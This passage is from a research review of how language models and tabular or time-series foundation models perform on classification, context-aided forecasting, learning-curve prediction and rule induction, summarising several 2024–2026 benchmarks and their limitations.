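The closest later test concerns classification. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 whole tables with numbered columns and did not let it use tools. Their evidence is experimental, and the paper proves no theorem, although an aside calls language models "provably" bad at such tasks.

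They first checked for memorisation by leaving every row of one class out of the examples. A method that learns only from the prompt can't predict a class it has never seen, so it should get all the left-out rows wrong. Claude got nearly all of them right on Iris and on a breast cancer dataset. The team dropped both datasets, along with two others that had been memorised and four on which no method could learn anything.

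On the remaining eleven, Claude scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 means always choosing the most common class and 1 means matching the best classical method. Garnelo and Czarnecki then tested five explanations.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes | Move the classes apart | Claude improved least and stayed far behind |
| Text format hides columns | Add the answer as one of up to 60 columns | Claude found and copied it |
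| Long numbers | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimals | No effect |
| Too many predictions at once | Ask for half or a quarter as many | No effect |
| Too many columns | Vary the number of columns | Claude got worse, classical methods did not |

For the last test, they replaced the original columns with random weighted sums of them, which changes the number of columns but keeps much of the information. With 16 or more columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than always choosing the most common class. Its performance declined in the same way when they spread simple two-column problems over as many as 64 columns, although this added no new information.

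This fits the earlier results. Claude 3 Opus did well on functions with one to four inputs, and Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched logistic regression on two columns but fell behind with more columns. With two columns, Claude Opus 4.6 classified points much like a nearest-neighbour method, agreeing with one on 91% of them. No classical method reproduced its predictions on the larger tables. Its explanations were also unreliable. Its predictions fitted the data in 10 of 20 two-column tasks, but its stated rule also fitted in only 6 of those 10.

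The experiments leave some room for doubt. Rounding shortens numbers but doesn't change how the tokenizer groups digits, so it only partly rules out tokenization as an explanation. The random sums also spread the useful information over every column, whereas in many real tables a few columns matter most. Claude had to answer within 60 seconds, which limited its reasoning. Garnelo works for a company that builds tabular models, but the paper describes its methods in enough detail for others to repeat them.

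### Learning from artificial tables

Tabular foundation models are first trained on tables whose columns carry no meaning. TabPFN introduced the approach for small tables. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger Google model with 400 million parameters, trained on hundreds of millions of artificial tables.

1. Draw a random causal graph, which specifies which columns depend on which, and a random function for each dependence.
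2. Generate the starting columns at random and compute the others from them. Turn some columns into categories, delete some entries and add errors to the labels.
3. Show the labels of some rows and hide the rest.
4. Adjust the network's weights to improve its predictions of the hidden labels.

Each table follows a different rule, so the network has to learn a general way of getting from labelled rows to predictions instead of memorizing one rule. Ideally, its prediction averages over all the processes that could have produced the table, as a forecast should for a series. For a real table, TabFM takes in the labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts without further training.

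The order of the rows carries no information. A table with four rows and three columns can be written in 4! × 3! = 144 ways, all equivalent, yet a language model may answer differently for each. It also processes each row with access only to the rows before it. TabFM lets every row draw on all the labelled rows through a weighted sum,

$$\sum_i \alpha_i v_i,$$

where the weight $\alpha_i$ and vector $v_i$ depend on what row $i$ contains, not on its position. A sum is the same in any order, so the network doesn't have to spend training on learning to ignore row order. In a time series the order does matter, so this advantage doesn't carry over to forecasting.

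Kong and Das (2026), in *Introducing TabFM*, call both rows and columns orderless, but reordering the columns can change TabFM's predictions, while reordering the rows does not. The model combines each column with certain neighbours and encodes the columns' relative positions. An extended version, TabFM+, combines 32 predictions, each made from an altered copy of the table with its columns shuffled.

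### Standings in 2026

TabArena compares methods on 51 real datasets and converts their wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess, with a standard random forest fixed at 1,000. *TabAbax* (2026) gives these November figures for some leading models. The win rate is the average share of comparisons won.

| Model | Elo | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 95% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 92% |
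| TabFM | 1,781 | 89% |
| EXAONE-Tabular | 1,742 | 87% |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,626 | 80% |

Boosted trees long dominated this kind of task, but in Kong and colleagues' September results, no boosted-tree model on its own was among the twelve best methods for either classification or regression. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the top ten contained only tabular foundation models and heavily optimised systems that select and combine models automatically. Garnelo and Czarnecki did not test a tabular foundation model, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost even to much simpler methods on their small tables.

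A language model can still improve these predictions by supplying knowledge of what the columns mean, which TabFM lacks. In TabFM-Auto, Gemini 3.8 Flash spends up to six hours writing code that prepares each dataset for TabFM, testing the code on the training rows and revising it. To predict aerofoil noise, for example, it added the Reynolds number, a standard quantity in fluid dynamics. TabFM-Auto beat plain TabFM on 41 of the 51 datasets and cut the error by more than 10% on ten. The median error reduction was 2.1% where the code changed the table and 0.3% where it only adjusted other settings. Running the same search with the column names hidden would show how much of the gain comes from knowing what the columns mean.

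## What text about a series adds to the forecast

Knowing what a series measures can improve a forecast, just as knowing what a table's columns mean can improve predictions about the table. Unlike column names, text about a series can also contain information about the future.

### A shop that closes on Friday

A shop sold 50, 54, 80 and 90 items from Wednesday to Saturday last week. This week it will be closed on Friday, and some of Friday's customers will come on Saturday instead.

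| | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True sales | 52 | 54 | 0 | 100 | – |
| Seasonal naive | 50 | 54 | 80 | 90 | 23 |
| Friday set to zero | 50 | 54 | 0 | 90 | 3 |
| Friday set to zero, Saturday raised | 50 | 54 | 0 | 98 | 1 |

A forecast based only on past sales has to average over what might happen on Friday. If the shop has closed on one Friday in fifty, a good forecast gives zero sales a probability of about 2%, and its median stays near 80. A note saying the shop will be closed this Friday raises that probability to nearly 100%. Even a better forecasting method couldn't do that from the sales history alone.

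Most of the improvement in the table comes from copying a fact out of the note. Only the last step, from an error of 3 to 1, requires knowledge of how shoppers behave, which the note doesn't contain. A numerical covariate, the kind of extra information in *WhatIf-Bench*, could also mark Friday as closed. But a numerical model has to learn what the mark means from earlier closures, whereas a language model has already learned from text that closed shops sell nothing.

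Units matter too. If the figures were in hundreds of euros and a customer had ordered goods worth €2,000 for Thursday, the model should add 20 to Thursday's forecast, but it would add 2,000 if it missed the unit.

### Context is Key

*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 71 tasks in which a good forecast requires the accompanying text. In one task, customers can't reach a cash machine for a known period, so withdrawals fall to zero. In another, the series will return to zero because it measures solar power, which stops at night, but a forecaster can learn this only from the text. About 95% of the tasks use real series. The team wrote the text by hand and changed the series to match when the text described an invented event.

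The score is a version of CRPS that gives extra weight to the steps the text is about:

$$\alpha\Big[\tfrac12\,\overline{\text{CRPS}}_{\text{affected}}+\tfrac12\,\overline{\text{CRPS}}_{\text{other}}+10\,\text{CRPS}(v,0)\Big].$$

Here $v$ is the amount by which a forecast breaks a limit stated in the text, and $\alpha$ is one divided by the typical range of the true future values. In the shop example, the range is 100 and Friday is the affected step, so the seasonal naive forecast scores (40 + 2) / 100 = 0.42. Setting Friday to zero improves the score to 0.02.

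| Forecaster | Receives the text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, whole forecast at once | Yes | 0.159 |
| Llama 3 70B, one value at a time | Yes | 0.236 |
| GPT-4o, whole forecast at once | Yes | 0.274 |
| Chronos | No | 0.326 |
| ARIMA | No | 0.475 |
| Time-LLM | Yes | 0.476 |

The text reduced Llama 3.1 405B's error by 67.1%, which implies a score of about 0.48 without it. That score is well behind Chronos's, so the model's whole lead came from the text. Some other language models depended less on the text. Several Llama 3 models that generated one value at a time beat at least five of the seven numerical methods on most tasks using only the series' history.

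How much the text helped also depended on its content. The next table compares Llama 3.1 405B with Chronos on tasks that include each kind of information.

| Kind of information | Llama 3.1 405B, with text | Chronos, without text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future events or limits | 0.075 | 0.379 | −80% |
| What the series measures and other lasting facts | 0.174 | 0.314 | −45% |
| Related variables | 0.164 | 0.255 | −36% |
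| Facts about the past | 0.146 | 0.179 | −18% |
| Causes | 0.398 | 0.460 | −13% |

The advantage was largest where the text describes the future directly and smallest where the model has to reason from a cause to its effect. The rows overlap, though, because many tasks combine several kinds of information.

The benchmark doesn't measure how much ordinary news or reports would help a forecast, because Williams and colleagues chose text that would be decisive. Human reviewers judged the chosen text relevant in 95% of the cases they checked.

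The language models also made some very large errors. A forecast counted as a significant failure if it missed by at least five times the range of the true values, and its score was capped at 5. GPT-4o had the best average rank of all the methods, but a few such failures raised its average error to 0.274. One occurred in a task whose text used scientific notation. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, did worse with the text than without it when it wrote the whole forecast at once.

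### Wrong scales and units

*LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) traced similar failures to scale and units. The study used language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and Time-MMD, a benchmark that pairs real series from nine fields with short reports.

The health series gives the percentage of patients with flu-like illness, which ranges from 0 to 8. Its reports include remarks about influenza, such as that a drug works against it, but no figures. When asked to reason before forecasting, Llama 3.1 8B wrote numbers that looked like counts of patients. Its mean squared error was 3 × 10¹⁴ in standardised units, equivalent to a miss of about 17 million standard deviations. Another series gives the number of people who receive food aid, which ranges from 18 million to 20 billion, and its reports never give the magnitude. All four language models had large errors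 on this series too, although Chronos also did badly because the numbers had recently surged. On economic series, whose reports include dollar amounts, the strongest of the four had an error of 0.059.

The prompt also contained 24 past values, which show the scale, so vague text can't be the whole explanation. The models must have failed to keep to those numbers. Nguyen and colleagues compared fields that differ in many ways, including how volatile the series are, so adding the unit and the usual range to the same reports would be a more direct test.

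### Language models as judges

As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues propose having a time-series foundation model produce every number and a language model choose among the results.

1. The foundation model proposes eight continuations for the next stretch of the horizon.
2. The language model decides whether the text is relevant to that stretch and, if so, ranks the eight.
3. The foundation model extends one continuation to the end of the horizon.
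4. The language model judges how well the complete forecast fits the text, on a scale from 0 to 9.

The system does this 64 times and returns more often to continuations that ranked or scored well. The judge's score is the average of the ten possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, so an even split between 6 and 8 gives 7. This separates forecasts that would otherwise get the same digit. The table gives results on Context is Key for two of the language models, with TimesFM as the foundation model.

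| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM alone, no text | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Language model writes the forecast | 0.267 | 0.784 |
| Language model reasons, then writes it | 0.220 | 0.593 |
| Language model judges 64 complete forecasts | 0.256 | 0.263 |
| Ranking, judging and search | 0.245 | 0.245 |

The search is more reliable, but it improves on the foundation model by only 1% to 6% across all the combinations tested. The best single result came from having Qwen2.5 7B reason and then write the numbers itself. The search can only choose among forecasts that the foundation model proposes. If the shop has never closed on a Friday, perhaps none of the proposals has zero sales that day, and even a perfect judge couldn't pick a correct one.

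The judge was also better at rejecting bad forecasts than at identifying the best ones. With TimesFM, its scores had almost no relation to the actual errors. Much of the benefit came from the ranking step. Without it, the score with Chronos worsened from 0.260 to 0.284, which is worse than the 0.274 of Chronos alone.

On Time-MMD, the search cut Chronos's error by up to 60%, but this is weak evidence that text helps. The baseline error came from one random Chronos sample per forecast, while the search picked a forecast close to the middle of 64 samples. The median of 64 plain Chronos samples would be a fairer baseline.

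Limiting the language model's role protects the forecast from irrelevant text. Mixing in sentences from other tasks raised error by 20% to 29% for the models that wrote the numbers themselves and by about 2% for the search. But the search is much slower, taking about two minutes per forecast with Chronos, compared with half a second for a forecast written directly. The experiments used small language models, so they don't show how the strongest current models would do in either role.

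### When text and numbers disagree

When a note about a closure contradicts last Friday's sales, the forecaster should believe the note. Other conflicts are harder to resolve. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters a series of 16 risk values and a written summary that implied the opposite outcome, and asked them to predict whether the next value would be above or below 0.5. The models were nearly always right when given only the correct source.

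When nothing indicated which source to trust, the Qwen3 models mostly followed the numbers, while Llama 3 and Mistral relied more on the text. Neither preference is a mistake, since nothing in such a prompt would let a model do better than 50%. But most models also gave more weight to whichever source came last, even though the order shouldn't matter.

The other tests gave the models a reason to prefer one source, and the models did best when timestamps showed that one source was newer. They were less consistent when the prompt described the text as corrupted or when half of the numbers were missing. A recent note about a closure is therefore a fairly strong cue for a forecaster, while a warning that last month's sales figures are unreliable may have less effect.

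Results were worst when the prompt included a wrong forecast and attributed it to an outside tool that had analysed the same observations. When this forecast came after the correct evidence, Qwen3 and Gemma often scored close to zero, while Llama 3 and Mistral were much less affected. The observations alone were enough for nearly perfect answers, so the forecast led the affected models to miss questions they could otherwise answer. Relying on a forecasting tool is often sensible, though, and Carletti and colleagues made theirs wrong every time. Such reliance could be a problem for systems such as MoiraiAgent, in which a language model receives a foundation model's forecast and decides how much to change it.

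### Tea Leaves

Context is Key was designed so that the text is decisive. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ordinary case, where text describes how a series came about but rarely indicates how it will continue. Its benchmark, Tea Leaves, consists of 682 public runs in which developers trained a language model and logged its progress. It includes 150 runs each of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, plus 232 runs that community members uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Pretraining and fine-tuning runs log a loss, which should fall, while reinforcement-learning runs mostly log a reward, which should rise.

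Each forecaster receives the first 20% of a run and predicts its value at eight later points. For loss curves, the first 20% consists of ten numbers, each an average over 2% of the run. The language models also receive the settings (such as the learning rate and the size of the model being trained), a description and excerpts of the code. The table gives skill scores relative to a forecast that repeats the last observed value.

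| Forecaster | Loss curves | Reward curves | Community runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

LC-PFN, the best curve fitter in the main comparison, is a network trained on artificial learning curves that takes only the numbers as input. The gap of 0.04 between LC-PFN and Claude Opus 5 on loss curves is small enough to be chance. On reward curves, which are much noisier, Claude Opus 5's lead of 0.29 is clear.

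Every method did much worse on the community runs, mainly because their logs are sparse. A typical 2% window contains 7 logged points in the community runs and 59 in the others. Removing identifying details from the descriptions, or adding more information from the models' web pages, changed the error by at most 4%.

Chronos-2 scored only 0.17 on loss curves, although time-series foundation models easily beat language models on GIFT-Eval-CTX. Ten values don't fill even one of Chronos-2's 16-value patches, so Zhao and colleagues had to interpolate between them. Language models are much better suited to a short, smooth curve with only eight values to predict than to hundreds of hourly readings.

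### Extrapolation and knowledge of training

To separate the two abilities, the team also gave the models the curve alone, and the curve with only the numerical settings.

| Model | Loss, curve only | Loss, with settings | Loss, with all text | Reward, curve only | Reward, with all text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.706 | 0.704 | 0.648 | 0.326 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.612 | 0.623 | 0.657 | 0.335 | 0.346 |
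| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.606 | 0.614 | 0.610 | 0.012 | −0.154 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.463 | 0.550 | 0.608 | −0.045 | 0.057 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.035 | −0.191 | −0.467 | −0.007 | −0.113 |

Claude Opus 5 with no text had the best result on loss curves, the only untrained language-model result clearly ahead of LC-PFN. The full text made its forecasts worse on loss curves, mainly on fine-tuning runs, but better on reward curves.

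Text helped most where the start of a curve was misleading. Many runs begin with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises slowly from near zero, so early progress is a poor guide to what follows. The text cut Claude Opus 5's error by 36% on pretraining runs where warmup filled at least half of the visible part, but raised it by 32% on the other pretraining runs. These groups come largely from different projects, so warmup may not be the only cause of the difference.

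GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna didn't seem to use the details of each description much. Swapping a run's description for that of another run from the same source hardly changed either model's error. A description may mainly have indicated what kind of run it was for.

The matching task tests knowledge of training directly. A model sees two complete curves and two sets of settings from the same group of experiments, and must match each curve to its settings. Claude Opus 5 was right 86% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 85%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better than guessing.

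When the models were given the start of a curve, they mostly extended it, and this knowledge hardly affected their forecasts. The team had each model forecast from the first 20% of a curve under both sets of settings, then matched each curve to the closer forecast. The matches were right 47% of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 49% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about what chance would give. On loss curves, swapping the settings moved GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast by 14% of the distance between the two curves, compared with 106% when it was given no curve.

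A description of a specific future change did affect the forecasts. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect after the first 20% of training, which was the only part the forecasters saw. When told about the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right in 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. All 36 pairs involve the same change, so this result is closer to one good judgement than to 36. Like the shop's note, the description gave the models information about an event that the curve couldn't yet show.

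### Related runs and tools

Adding more numerical data helped more than adding more text. For 125 loss curves, the team used each run's settings to find the three most similar runs among 1,726 and added their complete curves to the prompt. This cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%. Adding three random runs instead made almost no difference. A numerical network called FT-PFN, given the same three similar runs and the settings as numbers, did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol (0.82 against 0.80). The improvement therefore came from the related curves and didn't require a language model.

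Tools added little to forecasting skill. Both models could work for up to twenty turns with Python and the run's files, and in a second version with literature search. Claude Opus 5's skill rose by 0.09 on fine-tuning runs, or 0.11 with search, and changed by at most 0.07 elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol's skill did not improve. A forecast with tools cost between 2 and 18 times as much as a single answer.

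Training on past runs worked better, at least for loss curves. A 2-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 918 runs reached 0.66 from the curve and numerical settings, matching GPT-5.6 Sol when it was given all the text. Some of the 918 runs were distantly related to the test runs. On reward curves, the small model did worse than a forecast that repeats the last value.

### World knowledge and reading the numbers

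In Tea Leaves, most of the language models' lead over LC-PFN came from reading the numbers. On reward curves, Claude Opus 5 was 0.29 ahead with all the text and 0.19 ahead without it, so about two thirds of its lead came from the curve. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was about 95%. On loss curves, the text improved one of these two models' forecasts and worsened the other's. The split between numbers and text is approximate, because even without a description, a model can recognise a loss curve from its shape and apply knowledge about training.

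In *Context is Key*, the text accounts for all of Llama 3.1 405B's lead, but only part of that lead comes from knowledge of the world. The model needs such knowledge to work out that solar panels produce nothing at night, but it mostly needs to read the note to write zeros for a period when a cash machine is out of reach. Its advantage is 80% on tasks with future information and 13% on tasks with causal information, which suggests that stated facts contribute more than inference. Researchers could separate the two by translating each stated fact into a simple edit of Chronos's forecast, such as setting the affected steps to zero. Any lead the language model kept over the edited forecast would be better evidence of world knowledge.

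## Inferring a rule from numbers

A note about a closure gives the forecaster information about the future. Without a note, a model can still predict what comes next if it works out the rule behind the numbers. It has to propose a rule, check it against the data, and apply it to new cases. A model may do one of these steps well and another badly, so a score for the final answer doesn't show which step went wrong.

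### A wrong rule that fits seven terms

Suppose a sequence repeats the block 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Its first seven terms also fit a more obvious rule, alternation ($y_t=y_{t-2}$), which predicts that the eighth term is 1. The eighth term is actually 0, and this is the first evidence against alternation. A forecaster that saw only the first seven terms and used alternation to predict the next seven would get all of them wrong.

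In *Where Induction Runs Out*, Ganeshan (2026) built this sequence to mislead a simple learning program that looks for recurrences, which are formulas that link each term to the ones before it. Following the minimum description length principle, the program accepts a recurrence only if the recurrence and its starting terms take fewer bits to write down than the data. The bit counts come from Ganeshan's code lengths.

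| Terms seen | Bits to store the terms | Rule the program accepts | Bits for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 27 | Repeat every 2 terms | 20 |
| 8 | 29 | None | – |
| 16 | 55 | None | – |
| 17 | 57 | Repeat every 7 terms | 48 |

The program needs 17 terms to find the true rule because it considers every weighted sum of the previous seven terms, not just repetition. Such a rule has eight unknown coefficients, and the program requires two more equations than unknowns. Each term after the first seven supplies one equation, so the program needs 7 + 8 + 2 = 17 terms. A program that considered only repeating blocks could choose a block of seven at the eighth term, because no shorter block fits.

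A forecaster can be right six times out of seven on this sequence without using the true rule, by always predicting the opposite of the latest term. Copying by induction heads, which also doesn't use the rule, could do even better.

### Easy sequences and confident errors

Ganeshan measures a sequence's difficulty by the number of terms the program needs before it finds a rule. If the rule uses $r$ earlier terms, and its coefficients are polynomials of degree $d$ in the position, the predicted number is

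$$n=(r+1)(d+1)+r+2.$$

The Fibonacci numbers have $r=2$ and $d=0$, so the formula gives seven terms. The formula was exactly right for 41 of 46 well-known sequences and off by one for the other five. Difficulty depends on how many coefficients the data must determine, not on the size of the terms. Multiplying the Fibonacci numbers by a trillion makes the data longer to write down, but it lengthens the rule's starting terms in proportion.

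In real collections, the opening terms of a sequence often fit a rule that later terms break. Ganeshan ran the program on 20,000 sequences from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, using up to 30 terms of each. It found a recurrence that held for the full length of 2,780 sequences, and one that fitted the opening but failed later for another 1,887. The rule therefore failed in about 40% of the sequences for which the program found one. With at least 40 terms, the program still found no recurrence for 90% of the 1,887. The paper's abstract gives this 90%, instead of the 40%, as the share of sequences whose rule failed.

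Ganeshan then tested three language models on 60 sequences, divided into three groups by how the program had done on them. "Easy" sequences are those where the program found a rule and never had to revise it. "No rule" sequences are those where an early rule failed and the program found no replacement. Each model saw 20 terms of a sequence and predicted the next three. It also gave a formula if it had one, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and reported whether it recognised the sequence. A confident error is a wrong continuation with a confidence of 4 or 5.

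| Model | Confident errors, easy | Confident errors, no rule | Correct, easy and recognised | Correct, easy but not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 17 | 2 of 17 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 11 | 4 of 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 of 20 | 4 of 19 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 14 |

All three models made confident errors more often on the easy sequences than on the sequences without a rule, where Ganeshan had predicted such errors would be most common. The models declined to give a formula in 65% to 95% of cases where no rule existed. Ganeshan concludes that the models were recalling the easy sequences from their training data rather than inferring the rules, and that this made them confident.

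Recall explains Llama's correct answers, since Llama solved only sequences that it reported recognising, but it doesn't explain the errors. Llama got only one recognised sequence wrong, so at least 12 of its 13 confident errors were on sequences that it did not report recognising. Easy sequences look regular, which may make a model confident in the first rule it proposes.

The study is too small to settle this. Claude's two error counts differ by a single sequence, 12 of the 180 calls to the models failed, and the models themselves reported which sequences they recognized. "No rule" means only that the program found no recurrence of the kinds it considers. These sequences still had a correct continuation, because every sequence in the encyclopedia has a definition.

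### Failing to propose the right rule

Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, measured the steps separately. They used 100 functions that turn one list of numbers into another, for example by removing duplicates and sorting the rest from largest to smallest. GPT-4o received up to ten examples of each function and searched for the rule.

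1. Propose 64 rules in words.
2. Condense them into eight.
3. Write eight Python programs for each of these, run them on the examples, and revise those that fail up to three times.
4. Run the program that solved the most examples on one new list.

At least one of the 64 proposals was correct in 46.4% of trials, but a correct rule was still among the eight in only 34.5%. In those trials, a selected program solved the new list 95.9% of the time. GPT-4o's main difficulty was proposing the right rule, and once it had that rule in words, it rarely had trouble writing and running code for it.

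Condensing the proposals lost the correct rule in about a quarter of the trials in which the model had proposed it. The prompt for that step contained the 64 rules but none of the examples, so the model had to merge and discard rules without checking them. Testing every proposal before condensing might avoid much of this loss, but it would add computation to a search that already needs up to 257 model calls per trial.

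The final test was also a weak check. A selected program solved the new list in 62.0% of trials, far more often than the model had proposed a correct rule. Another language model judged that 45.4% of the programs that passed did not implement the true rule. In a quarter of the trials that passed, no program had solved all the examples. A wrong rule can pass if it gives the same output as the true rule on the one new list, just as alternation and a block of seven give the same seventh term in the binary sequence.

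The 62.0% includes every trial in which at least one of the programs that tied for best on the examples was right. Averaging over the tied programs instead gives 48.7%. GPT-4o scored 35.9% when it wrote a program directly, and people scored 52.1%, so proposing rules in words first helped GPT-4o and brought it close to human accuracy.

### Failing to look for counterexamples

In these experiments, the researchers chose the examples. A model that can choose its own may check a rule badly by picking tests that can't refute it. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this mistake in people in 1960. He told participants that 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and had them propose other triples to discover it. Someone who suspected "even numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fit. But the true rule was any rising sequence, so every triple that fit the suspected rule would also fit the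 true one. Trying 1, 2, 3, which fits only the true rule, would show that the suspected rule was too narrow.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) gave 12 language models a version of this game with words. A model might be shown three vertebrates when the hidden rule is "animals", then have 20 turns to propose triples or guess the rule. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its 100 games, while the best model without extended reasoning won 41%. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests used triples it predicted would fit its current guess at the rule, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Across all 12 models, those that ran more of these confirming tests won less often.

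A confirming test can be useful when the suspected rule is too broad, because a triple that fits the rule can receive a "no" and refute it. But for nearly every model, the suspected rule was narrower than the true one on most turns, so only a triple that didn't fit the suspected rule could refute it.

In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues had models play the game with numbers and tried to change how they tested their guesses. One prompt told the model to make each new triple the opposite of the last in some respect. Another told it to track two complementary rules. Averaged over the two prompts, the success rate of six reasoning models rose from 42% to 56%. This is better evidence that testing matters than a correlation between models. For five models run without extended reasoning, the prompt about opposites raised the average success rate only from 19% to 25%,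 and the prompt about complementary rules lowered it to 13%.

Models can also improve without better testing. Extended reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though the model then ran a smaller share of tests that contradicted its guess. It presumably proposed better rules. Poor proposals also seem to contribute to losses in FalsifyBench. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it considered at least one rule about spelling, such as a shared first letter. But lost games last longer, which gives a model more chances to propose such a rule.

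### Applying a relationship to new values

A forecaster usually can't run experiments, but it may have to apply a relationship under conditions missing from the history. *WhatIf-Bench* tests this with 37,665 tasks built from simulations of a data centre, a power grid, a road junction and a water network. The researchers generated realistic series with the simulators, then imposed their own formulas for how each covariate changes the target, so the correct forecast is known exactly, without added noise. The language models saw only placeholder names, so they couldn't use knowledge of data centres or traffic.

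Each history begins with a period with the covariates at their normal settings. Between 1 and 64 events follow, each with one to five covariates changing temporarily and the target responding. The model receives the covariates' future values and forecasts the target through one final event. In a "Replay" task, the covariates in this event repeat values from a past event, and in a "Novel" task they go beyond the range in the history.

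One formula describes how active processor time changes when the number of cores is multiplied by $f$:

$$y'=\big(1+0.4(f-1)\big)\,y .$$

If the normal value $y$ is 100, past events with $f=2$, 4 and 8 give 140, 220 and 380. A Replay event with $f=4$ gives 220 again, so a model can copy the earlier value. A Novel event with $f=15$ gives 660, but copying the closest past event would give 380.

The table shows skill scores, in percent, relative to a forecast that repeats the last value. The language models used high reasoning effort. Scores marked "about" follow from the paper's other figures.

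| Forecaster | Overall | Replay | Novel | Drop in points | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5 | 84.8 | 50.3 | 34.5 | 270 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 | 84.3 | 42.6 | 41.7 | 355 |
| t0-gamma | 64.5 | 77.3 | about 44 | about 33 | 0.04 |
| TimesFM-3 | 61.6 | about 75 | about 42 | about 33 | 0.42 |
| TS-ICL | 61.3 | 80.4 | 23.6 | 56.8 | 0.08 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 42.9 | 65.0 | 6.7 | 58.3 | 0.07 |
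| Linear regression | 26.2 | 49.0 | −6.7 | 55.7 | 0.002 |

t0-gamma, TimesFM-3 and TS-ICL are the best of the seven foundation models tested. The other four scored between 46.7% and 59.2% overall, and they also did worse on Novel tasks. Boosted trees fail there for a simple reason. They build forecasts from averages of past outcomes, so in the processor example they couldn't forecast much above 380. Tuning XGBoost on the test set itself raised its Novel score only to 15.8%.

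The scoring understates the language models' lead. They gave only a median forecast, while the foundation models' scores average over nine quantiles, most of which have a lower loss than the median. On the median alone, t0-gamma scores 58.4% and Claude still scores 72.5%. But on the main measure, t0-gamma beat the other forecasters slightly more often than Claude did (66.2% of comparisons against 63.2%). Claude's higher average probably comes from some nearly perfect forecasts, which count heavily in a geometric mean. For example, a forecaster with a hundredth of the baseline's error on one task and the same error as the baseline on another gets a skill score of 90%.

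These results differ greatly from those on GIFT-Eval-CTX, where Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than the seasonal naive forecast at medium and long horizons. The series in WhatIf-Bench have no added noise, and the last value is usually an easier baseline to beat than the seasonal naive forecast. The prompt also listed every future time step, and the researchers asked again up to ten times if an answer was incomplete. This mostly removes the miscounting that hurt Claude in GIFT-Eval-CTX.

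The language models are also far slower. Claude takes about 6,000 times as long per series as t0-gamma, so forecasting 1,000 series one after another would take Claude about 75 hours and t0-gamma 43 seconds. Claude's time includes communication with a remote server, while t0-gamma ran on a dedicated A100 chip.

### Rule use or interpolation

A good Replay score isn't evidence that a model has inferred a rule, because the model can match the covariates to a past event and reuse the response. Novel tasks are more informative. In those with a single covariate, the values lay outside the historical range, but both language models still scored 75%. Interpolation between past events can't explain this, so the models must have extended the relationship, either by using a formula or by continuing its general shape.

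With five covariates, Claude's score on Novel tasks fell to 19% and Gemini's to 15%, below t0-gamma's 27%. On Replay tasks, the number of covariates made little difference. A forecaster using the formulas would not lose accuracy as covariates were added, so the language models evidently had not inferred the full rule.

Some histories don't contain enough information to infer the rule. If a single event changes five covariates at once, no forecaster can tell their effects apart. The researchers also chose many of the constants that combine these effects so that the effects would be visible, not to match the real system. More events raised Claude's Novel score from 24% with one event to 58% with 64, but this was still well below its Replay score. At least some of the failure is therefore probably due to the model rather than to missing information.

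The researchers asked for forecasts but not formulas, so the results can't show whether a model had an explicit rule. Gemini's overall score rose from 58.2% to 70.0% when its reasoning effort was raised from medium to high. At high effort it may have been working out formulas, but longer reasoning could also help it match and adjust past events more carefully.

In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested whether language models that label cases accurately can also state the rule behind the labels. They gave four older open models 100 or 200 labelled examples whose attributes were low, medium or high, and made sure that only one rule fitted them. The models often labelled new cases accurately but stated the wrong rule, typically by including irrelevant attributes or allowing too many levels. Telling the models the relevant attributes and their correct levels helped a lot, but adding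 one wrong level could undo much of the gain. Training the models to state rules improved their statements without harming their predictions, so part of the failure came from a lack of such training.

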